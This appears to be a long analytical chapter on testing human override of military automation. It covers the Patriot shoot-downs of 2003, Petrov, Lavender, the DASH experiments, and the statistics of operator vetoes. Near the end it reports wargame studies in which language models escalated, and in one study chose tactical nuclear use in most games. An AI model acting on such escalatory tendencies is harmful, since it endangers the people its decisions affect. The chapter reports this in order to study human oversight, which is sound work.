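Suppose a system proposes 100 actions, ten of them wrong. The operator judges 80 of them perfectly but never sees the other 20, two of which are wrong. If each action needs the operator's consent, none of those 20 happen, including the 18 good ones. If actions go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, all 20 happen, including the two bad ones. Veto is clearly better for sending drones on patrol. Consent is better if a bad action could kill a bystander and losing a good one would delay things by a few minutes.

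Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has two firing modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely, so the Army first told crews not to use the mode. But after Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the mode. Hawley's main criticism is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the system.

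### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several factors that contributed to a Patriot battery shooting down the Tornado. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and the descending aircraft met them. The aircraft's identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react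 quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

By this account the crew launched the missile themselves, so a human consented, but they had little basis for refusing. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US. They could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

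Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot. Hawley explains that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was available. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

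The standby arrangement had turned control by veto into control by consent, but the command for giving consent was "ready" rather than "fire". Testers can look for this fault by asking operators, just before they use a control, what they expect to happen next.

According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, and that their matching reports made everyone more confident. In the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch, whereas Hawley maintains that the director never meant to fire.

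The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight, and he considers that recommendation a case of hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements could be true if commanders rejected the board's recommendation.

The two aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

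The Defense Science Board task force thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not the 2003 Iraq war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a classifier that mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

The panel recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. A spokesman for Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. That claim is compatible with the panel's criticism, which was largely about the design.

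After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

### What an operator needs in order to override

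The Tornado's attackers were free to hold fire, but they lacked the time and information to use that freedom well. A usable override needs five things, which testers can check in the harbour mission:

| The operator needs | Test | The override fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A visible option | The system recommends the label "hostile", and the operator tries to refuse it | The operator cannot find the control or mistakes what it does |
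| Enough time | A drone starts a wrong action, and testers time the stop command | The command arrives too late to have any effect |
| Information the system did not supply | The software relies on a false report while a separate camera shows the boat | The operator can see only the report and the software's label |
| Authority | The commander presses for a quick approval when the operator has good reason to refuse | The operator approves, or waits for permission they don't need |
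| No penalty for reasonable use | Assessors review a reasonable override that ended badly and an equally reasonable approval that ended badly | They mark the override down more |

An operator has to send a stop command early enough for it to arrive and take effect in time. If a missile flies for 20 seconds, and the abort signal takes two seconds to arrive and one to work, pressing the button after the 17th second is too late. Testers also have to allow time for the operator to notice the problem and decide what to do, as in the time budget for taking back a drone.

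Refusing a recommendation should take no more effort than approving it. Suppose approval takes one click and refusal requires a 45-second form. An operator who receives 80 recommendations an hour gets one every 45 seconds on average, so filling in the form would take all the time before the next one. Some operators would start approving doubtful recommendations to keep up.

A crew may also have the authority to stop an attack and not use it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, part of a carrier group under attack in the Red Sea, shot down an American F/A-18 and fired at another. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about a fault in the ship's identification system. Both airmen in the first jet survived, and the missile fired at the second jet deactivated before impact.

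The Navy's investigation blamed poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", as reported in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. Task & Purpose reported that the investigation also found the admiral in charge of the carrier group should have stopped the second shot. A test could reproduce the problem by having someone playing a senior officer give a mistaken order, and could record who objects and how soon.

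Crews also learn from how their superiors treated the last person who overrode the system. If a commander punishes a missed interception but excuses a mistaken shot, operators have a reason to let the system fire.

Human override depends on training. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. After 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. Yet in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Override tests should therefore include situations that the crew has never rehearsed.

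### Which limits an operator may lift

Gaetjens and colleagues ask whether operators and commanders should be able to override the system in all cases. People sometimes break a policy for a good reason, such as knowing that it is out of date, but others could abuse the same freedom. A sensible answer depends on where the limit comes from:

| Limit | Example | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal prohibition | No attacks on civilians | Nobody |
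| Rules of engagement | No flights across a border | The authority that issued them, within the law |
| Safety rule | A minimum distance between drones | Whoever controls the airspace, after confirming there is no danger |
| Standing policy | Avoid an area reserved for an exercise that ended last week | The policy's owner or a duty officer |
| Planning preference | Take the route that uses least fuel | The operator |

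Nobody may lift a legal prohibition, but the software might apply it to the wrong facts. Suppose a database lists a building as a hospital, but the hospital moved out a year ago. An operator should be able to challenge the record, and a commander with legal advice should decide whether to correct it. The prohibition on attacking hospitals stays in force throughout. A correction that would permit an attack should require much stronger evidence than one that would prevent one.

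Software can enforce only laws that are clear enough to write as rules. Deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive takes judgment, so an operator should not assume that an action is legal because the software doesn't block it. In AIM, command has to approve a step called "Target engagement authorised" before a weapon release, and no override should let the operator complete that step alone.

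In the blocked-route scenario, a duty officer could reasonably lift the airspace rule for one flight, but not a rule that keeps two drones apart.

Each waiver should expire after one flight or a short period, and the system should record who granted it and why. If operators request the same waiver 30 times a month, the policy probably needs changing. Refusing all waivers is also risky because, as Gaetjens and colleagues warn, people who distrust a system may try to work around it. An operator who enters a false destination to get a route approved gives everyone else false information about the flight.

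### Counting good and bad overrides

Having a usable override does not mean that people will use it well. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. Three operators handle them as follows:

| | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Errors left | Override rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Operator A | 4 | 9 | 25 | 6.5% |
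| Operator B | 16 | 9 | 13 | 12.5% |
| Operator C | 4 | 21 | 37 | 12.5% |

Operator A accepts 16 wrong recommendations and rejects nine right ones, for 25 errors in total, five more than the machine makes alone. Operator B accepts four wrong ones and rejects nine right ones, for 13 errors. B overrides almost twice as often as A and makes about half as many errors. But C overrides as often as B and makes the most errors, so the override rate alone cannot show whether overriding helps.

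An operator's overrides help if they reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. Only four of A's 13 overrides were justified, compared with 16 of B's 25. This test assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation solves the problem and that all errors are equally serious.

In practice, the two kinds of error differ in how much harm they do. If accepting a wrong recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the machine alone causes 200 units of harm, compared with 169 with operator A and 49 with operator B, so even A is an improvement. In missile defence, rejecting a right recommendation may be the more harmful error. If it is five times as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the machine alone causes 20 units of harm, compared with 61 with A and 49 with B, so both operators make things worse.

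A good operator can start to add more errors than they prevent as the machine improves. Operator B catches 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and rejects 5 per cent of right ones. If an upgrade cuts the machine's errors to two in 200 and B's habits stay the same, the final decisions will contain about ten errors, mostly because B rejects good advice. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, B helps only while the machine gets more than about 12 in 200 recommendations wrong. Testers should therefore repeat the count after every major software change.

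### Petrov and the false missile warning

The best-known override of a military computer took place just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported the launch of one American nuclear missile and then four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018). Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false and did not report an attack. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

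Petrov used information that the warning system did not take into account. He said in later interviews that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had not confirmed a launch. By his own account, his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. Officers who hear about the reprimand have one more reason to follow the computer.

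Keating suggests Petrov is the sort of person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. But one success does not show how reliable such people are. Petrov admitted he had never been certain, and he became famous because he was right. An exercise based on his story should include scenarios in which the attack is real as well as false alarms.

### Lavender and approval as a formality

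Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, reportedly gave Israeli officers in the Gaza war tens of thousands of names to judge, compared with Petrov's single alarm. The journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of the system in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on intelligence sources. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without checking its reasons or the raw intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". The investigation put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent.

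The army disputes this account. It says that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. The army said in a statement quoted by The Conversation that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts partly compatible. In both, software gathers information and a human approves the result, but the accounts differ on how much checking happened in between. An official requirement to examine each target does not prove officers did so, and a few anonymous sources cannot establish how every unit worked. Much of the later coverage repeats the same investigation, so it adds little independent evidence. Records of how long officers spent on each name, what they opened and how many names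 they rejected would help settle the matter, but the army does not appear to have published any.

If the sources are right, the check could have caught very few mistakes. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 100 people listed by mistake, ten of them women. An officer who checks only the target's sex removes those ten names and approves the other 990, of which 90 are still wrong. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent, even though a human has approved every remaining name.

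Officers' checking may also have weakened over time. Common Dreams reported that, according to a source identified as B., officers at first made sure the machine had not got confused but later came to rely on it. A one-hour test would miss that change. Testers could plant the same kinds of error on an operator's first day and again after several weeks, then compare how many the operator catches.

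In a statement to UN talks, the US government acknowledged that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" would exercise little judgment, if any (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

Volume makes this more likely. Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, or about one every 50 seconds. Ukrainian officials say the system filters information for human judgment and does not replace that judgment. If each identification needed five minutes of checking, the work would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each. A command that assigns only five reviewers limits them to an average of about one minute per identification.

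### Does a human veto improve outcomes?

Supporters of a human veto argue that people can notice things the system was never built to consider. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers good civilian evidence for this. It examined child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania, where a fault had caused software to show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Like Petrov, but unlike those who shot down the Tornado, they also had information besides the system's output.

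Ray Ramos defends human judgment despite having made a serious mistake himself. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised an attack, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

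Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped. He still wants humans to make lethal decisions in ground combat, because those decisions depend on inferring people's intentions. A child crouching by a road, for example, could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as the open ocean. He identifies what a machine would need to do well, but does not show that exhausted soldiers do it better.

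The case against a veto starts with that exhaustion. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) points out that stress, uncertainty and organisational pressure make human decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data under attack, and in the automation-bias experiments people often gave up correct answers when a machine disagreed. Hawley warns that a mass attack could overwhelm operators who supervise each interception too closely, and The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception in such an attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire.

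Research outside the military also gives reason for caution. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Few experiments resembled a command post, but the pattern matches the calculation for operator B.

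A veto over individual decisions is most useful when the operator has a separate source of information and enough time to consult it. Planned strikes and the labelling of boats often meet both conditions. Defence against a mass missile attack usually meets neither, so it is better suited to decisions made in advance. For Patriot, this means setting the conditions for switching automatic mode on and off. Patriot crews in 2003 had few options between trusting automatic mode and switching it off. If they had been able to exempt a corridor for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board later recommended, they could have protected friendly pilots without having to judge each track within a minute.

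## Running the scenarios with operators and counting the results

Whether an operator's veto does more good than harm depends on how many wrong and how many right recommendations the operator rejects. To measure those numbers, a team has to run its scenarios with operators enough times to tell a pattern from chance.

### From table-top discussion to live exercise

The cheapest way to run a scenario is to talk it through. A facilitator takes an operator, a commander, a lawyer and an engineer through the harbour mission minute by minute. The group can get through several scenarios in a day, and it may well discover that the operator and the commander each thought the other could change a boat's label. But it cannot learn whether the operator would have noticed the contradictory camera image, because the facilitator has pointed it out. A lively discussion can also convince people of something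 false. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group's report, distinguishes a game's validity, which depends partly on honest and complete reporting, from its utility, which can be negative.

In a simulation, operators work at the real console or a copy of it while software generates the drones and boats. Testers can run the same scenario at hazy dusk 50 times, change one detail and time every click. But the simulation won't include glare on the water or a radio that cuts out every few seconds unless somebody built them in.

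Those troubles arise naturally in a live exercise, but it can be repeated only a few times, and safety staff will step in before a drone hits a boat. Testers therefore often combine live exercises with simulation, as AIM's developers did in 2018 with six live vehicles and 11 simulated ones. Gaetjens and colleagues advise militaries to deploy an AI system only after experiments, simulation and limited live trials have shown that it works. When something unexpected happens in a live run, testers should rerun the scenario in the simulator to find out how often it happens.

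### People alone, the system alone, and both together

A useful test of the harbour software has three conditions. Some crews label boats without it, the software labels the same boats with nobody checking, and other crews label them with its help. Testers need the first condition to tell whether the software helps the crews, and the second to tell whether the crews improve on the software's own results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the combination often performs worse than the better of the two alone. Richard and colleagues left human supervision out of their assessment of testing methods because it requires experiments with people, but they point out that testers need a known level of performance to judge whether operators rely on a system too much or too little.

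The order of the runs also affects the results. Suppose crews take ten minutes per boat in the morning without the software and six in the afternoon with it. If practice alone would have brought them down to eight, the software saved two minutes rather than four. Half the crews should therefore start with the software, and testers should vary the order of the scenarios in the same way.

The participants should be the people who will use the system, including the inexperienced ones. Students can show that a screen is confusing, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained operator defers to the system. Trained operators are scarce, which leads to very small trials. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, had three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rate a tool that answers questions from tactical manuals. The pilots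 rated three language models' answers to five questions, and the models' averages ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. If every pilot rated every answer, each model received 15 ratings and the best beat the worst by six points in total, a gap that one pilot could account for by rating one model generously. Three pilots were enough to show that the tool often needed to retrieve more relevant passages, but the trial did not test whether pilots make better decisions with the tool.

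### How often the system should be wrong

Suppose the harbour software mislabels one boat in 100. If 12 operators each judge 25 labels, the test will contain about three errors, too few to estimate what share the operators would catch. Testers could plant errors in one label in five, which would give them 60 errors. But operators would soon learn to distrust the software, and would probably check it more carefully than they would on a real mission.

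It is better to run two kinds of session. One contains many errors and shows which mistakes operators can detect when they are alert. In the other, the software is right 200 times and then wrong once. Each operator can do the second kind only once, because afterwards they will expect an error, so these sessions require many operators. If ten out of 40 operators accept the wrong label, the estimate is 25 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 14 to 40 per cent.

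Operators in any test suspect a trick. Testers can truthfully tell them that the test is about how crews and software work together, without revealing which runs contain a fault. The fault should not always come at the same minute or just after a message from the commander, and some runs without a fault should include the same oddities as the faulty ones. Operators who have finished should not brief those who are waiting. Afterwards, testers should ask operators what they thought the test was about, separately analyse the results of those who guessed correctly, and explain the planted errors, especially to anyone who has just killed a fishing crew in the simulation.

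### What to record

An overall accuracy score is not enough to explain why an operator failed. For each run, testers need at least the following:

| Record | How to get it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Start the clock when the contradiction appears and stop it at the first relevant action | A very fast response may be approval by reflex |
| What the operator looked at | Log every file opened; track the eyes | Someone can look straight at a warning without taking it in |
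| Acceptances | Count right and wrong recommendations separately | Too few wrong ones to compare |
| Workload | Ask for ratings straight after the run | A run may feel easy because the operator dropped tasks |
| Reasons | Replay the run and ask about each decision | Operators who know the ending may rebuild their reasons to fit it |

Testers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland introduced in 1988. Operators rate six aspects of the work, such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration, on scales from 0 to 100. Testers should use eye tracking and voice analysis only alongside these ratings until both methods have been shown to work on many kinds of people.

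AIM's operators rated their own awareness of the situation as high in 2018, but people do not know what they have missed. The engineer Mica Endsley devised a more direct check in the 1980s. Testers freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operators, for example, where each boat is and which one is getting closer. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

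In 2018, observers used DARRT (the DSTG Assessment and Review Research Tool) to bookmark moments of difficulty, giving developers feedback during the runs and in reviews afterwards. In the harbour test, an observer might place a bookmark when the operator opens the same menu three times. During the replay, the tester would jump to that point and ask what the operator was looking for. Bookmarking saves hours of searching through recordings and catches problems that nobody thought to measure.

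Observers can only bookmark trouble they can see, however, and an operator who calmly approves a false "hostile" label gives no visible sign of the mistake. The simulator should therefore bookmark every planted fault itself, whether or not an observer noticed anything. Having two observers work separately would also show how much the bookmarks depend on who is watching.

### Covering the combinations

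The harbour test might vary six things: visibility, the operator's workload, the age of the intelligence report, the quality of the radio link, the type of boat and the operator's experience. With three levels of each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. At 20 minutes a run, trying each one once would take 243 hours.

Pairwise testing reduces this by making sure that every level of each factor meets every level of each other factor at least once. Three factors are enough to show the method. They have 27 combinations, but nine runs cover every pair. Each cell below is one run and gives the age of the report:

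| | 2 tasks | 6 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| **Haze** | 1 hour | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| **Fog** | 4 hours | 5 minutes | 1 hour |

The scenarios combine fog with every workload and every report age, and a four-hour-old report with every workload and every kind of weather. The six factors give 135 pairs of values, which about 12 to 15 scenarios can cover in four to five hours of runs.

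Pairwise testing needs fewer runs, but it makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. If an operator fails in fog with six tasks and a new report, testers have to repeat the run, changing one factor at a time, to learn whether the fog, the tasks or something else was responsible. Pairwise testing can also miss faults that occur only when three conditions combine. Six factors have 540 such combinations, and 12 scenarios can cover at most 240 of them. The failure at Minab may have required all three of an old record, an unlinked note and commanders in a hurry. A team should add scenarios by hand for the combinations that worry it most.

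### How many trials are enough

Covering every pair shows where to look for failures but not how often they happen. Suppose a failure means that the operator approves a "hostile" label on a fishing boat. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim at 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent or less:

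| Claim | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Testers have to set the number of trials before they start. If they add trials whenever a failure spoils the result, even a bad system will eventually produce a run with few or no failures.

The table assumes that the trials are independent, and trials by the same operator are not. Someone who never opens the data history will make the same mistake again and again. If 12 operators do 25 trials each, and trials by one operator correlate at 0.2, a standard correction gives:

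Effective trials = 300 / (1 + (25 − 1) × 0.2) = 300 / 5.8 ≈ 52

So 300 trials without a failure would not quite support a claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. Longer sessions would barely help, because each of the 12 operators would need to do 236 trials to reach the equivalent of 59 independent trials, and no number of trials would take the total past the equivalent of 60. If 60 operators did five trials each, the same 300 trials would be equivalent to about 167 independent ones. To support a rate below 1 per cent at five trials each, the team would need about 108 operators, more than many militaries could spare for a prototype.

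The correction is approximate, and the 0.2 has to come from earlier tests, because a test in which nobody fails can't be used to estimate how correlated failures are.

Comparing two designs also requires many judgements. Suppose operators accept 40 per cent of wrong labels with the old screen and 25 per cent with a new one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, testers need about 150 independent judgements of wrong labels on each screen. They need fewer if every operator uses both screens, because differences in how careful the operators are then affect both screens alike.

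Richard and colleagues explain that testers should run the complete mission repeatedly when software works in several steps, because the variation measured in single answers does not show how much a chain of steps will vary.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has been comparing crews with and without AI in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing a tool for one small part of air battle management, and military crews try it in simulated combat.

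The tools in the first Air Force DASH sprint, in April 2025, recommended possible and permitted actions for dealing with something on the battlefield, from attack to rescue. In the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), crews worked through one scenario with their usual equipment and then similar ones with the new tools. Average decision time fell to about a seventh, and the machines made about as many errors as people. Because the tools always came second, practice could explain some of the gain, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

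In July 2025, the second DASH dealt with choosing the best weapon for a target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the crew took 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

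Published figures for how much faster the machines were range from 16 to 400 times. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reached 400 by comparing plans per second. Comparing waiting times, eight seconds for the machines and 16 minutes for the humans, gives 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the figure at 16 in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

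None of the three comparisons clearly includes the time a person needs to check the result. If an officer takes two minutes per plan, checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the crew took to write its three plans. Checking only the top three takes six minutes, which still saves time. The mistakes were also subtle, as Breaking Defense notes, so finding them takes expertise.

The number of solutions makes this worse. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, although a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 300 solutions would include 90 invalid ones. Since the software ranked its solutions, the useful measure would be how many of the top three were valid, but the Air Force does not appear to have published that.

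In the third DASH, in September 2025, the tools had to generate whole courses of action, such as how to protect a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of those written by people. The tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19.

Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the people forgot much of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned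 up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. This kind of planning is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. None of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use.

The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of seven teams. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans and had a true rate of 85 per cent, the highest score would be about 93 per cent on average. A fair test would use one set of problems to choose the winner and another to measure its score.

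Henley reports that the simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Claude's example of what went wrong in July was an infrared weapon sent into cloud, so the September score may show little about whether the developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

### Who decided that a plan was viable

The comparison of 97 with 48 per cent depends on who judged the plans, by what standard, and whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The Air Force does not appear to have published these details for the third DASH, or the number of plans behind the percentages. If people wrote 25 plans and 12 passed, for example, their true pass rate could plausibly lie between 30 and 67 per cent, and the range would be wider if the same crew wrote several of the plans.

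The closest public description is of an earlier five-day sprint in September 2024. Joint Base San Antonio's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024) reports that the organisers considered speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Completeness meant that the machine had considered every available asset and had not ignored options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". A call for companies to join a DASH on courses of action, reposted by BidNet Direct, adds the number of decisions a team misses and the operator's confidence in the solution. These criteria are reasonable, but two officers could apply them differently to the same plan.

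Physical possibility and tactical soundness also leave out much of what matters ethically, because a plan can satisfy both and still endanger a village. The designers of the first DASH required recommendations to stay within the rules of engagement, but the published results of the series include no separate count of violations or expected civilian harm.

At least two judges who had no part in the experiment should separately score the plans, which should all be in the same format and not reveal their author. Testers then have to check that the judges agree more often than they would by chance. If each judge passes 90 per cent of the plans, they will agree on 82 per cent even if they decide at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement on 85 per cent would therefore be weak evidence that they share a standard.

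In May 2026 the Air Force instead brought judges and developers closer together. Its MASH experiment linked three tools from different teams, one to identify possible actions, one to match weapons and one to build the plan. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, a repost of the official release, describes the operators as "expert evaluators" who gave feedback to developers sitting directly behind them. This arrangement is excellent for improving software quickly but poor for measuring its quality, because people who have spent a week shaping a tool are no longer neutral about its output.

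One captain said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool it could do five or six, though the team had also gained a week of practice. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that the analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions. Accuracy will be at least as important as speed, because errors can build up along the chain. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 per cent of the time.

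Another DASH in mid-2026 improved the method. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured runs in real time, both with and without the tools, and scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. Such a change is a good test of both the software and the crew, because the software may keep applying the old rules and the crew may not notice. Henley gives no figures for how either performed.

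### Wargames with people and language models

A team that can't find enough operators might use language models in their place. A few wargame studies offer some evidence on whether this would work. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the US and China in teams, and then had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The models' behaviour also depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it first simulated a discussion among the players.

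Those simulated discussions were unnaturally harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the models chose. This is a serious defect for testing overrides, where much depends on whether a hesitant lieutenant will contradict a confident commander. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may simulate people better, but a team would have to show that by comparing them with its own operators.

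Other studies have no human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight simulated countries, and all five showed some tendency to escalate. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. That rate is alarming, but people in a game with no real victims might also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders would. Researchers would need a human group playing the same game to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the rules.

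Language models can still save effort in the harbour test by writing the radio chatter, playing the crew of the fishing boat or trying out a scenario before any operator sees it. They should not supply the figure for how many wrong labels an operator accepts.

### Fear, fatigue and responsibility

Simulations with human players are also limited, because nobody in them can die. A critic could argue that operators' behavior in a safe, comfortable room is little guide to how they would behave when exhausted and when they might be about to kill someone or be killed.

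There is good evidence that fear changes decisions. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had 36 police officers decide whether to shoot at suspects in a video, some with a gun and some surrendering (*Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, 2012). When a device could fire small plastic bullets back at them, the officers shot more often at surrendering suspects, and their shots were less accurate. A test without this threat would have underestimated these errors.

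The same experiment also helps answer the critic, since a mild threat was enough to produce the effect in a laboratory. Testers can reproduce fatigue more directly by running the harbour scenario at the end of a night shift. They can also add noise, a queue of other tasks and an impatient commander. A sense of responsibility is harder to create. Making operators explain their decisions to a real commander afterwards may create some of it, but it will not make them believe that they have killed a fishing crew.

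Failures in a simulator are more informative than successes. If rested operators cannot stop a drone in time when nothing is at stake, frightened ones are unlikely to manage it. If the rested operators succeed, the result is closer to a best case. Suppose operators accept 20 per cent of wrong labels when rested and 35 per cent after a night without sleep. A commander planning for a long battle should use the second figure and assume that the rate in combat could be higher.

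Comparisons between two screens are more reliable than absolute rates because operators use both in the same artificially calm setting. But the screens' ranking could reverse in combat. A detailed screen may help an operator who has time to read it and overwhelm one who is scared, so testers should repeat the comparison under the hardest conditions they can safely and ethically create.

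## Deciding what the results justify

Once the testers have counted the results, an official has to decide whether they justify putting the system into service. The harbour software might pass every scenario in spring and still fail in autumn because a new fishing fleet has arrived with boats unlike those in the tests. The test results would still be correct, but it would be a mistake to assume that they applied to the harbour in autumn.

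### Claims, evidence and argument

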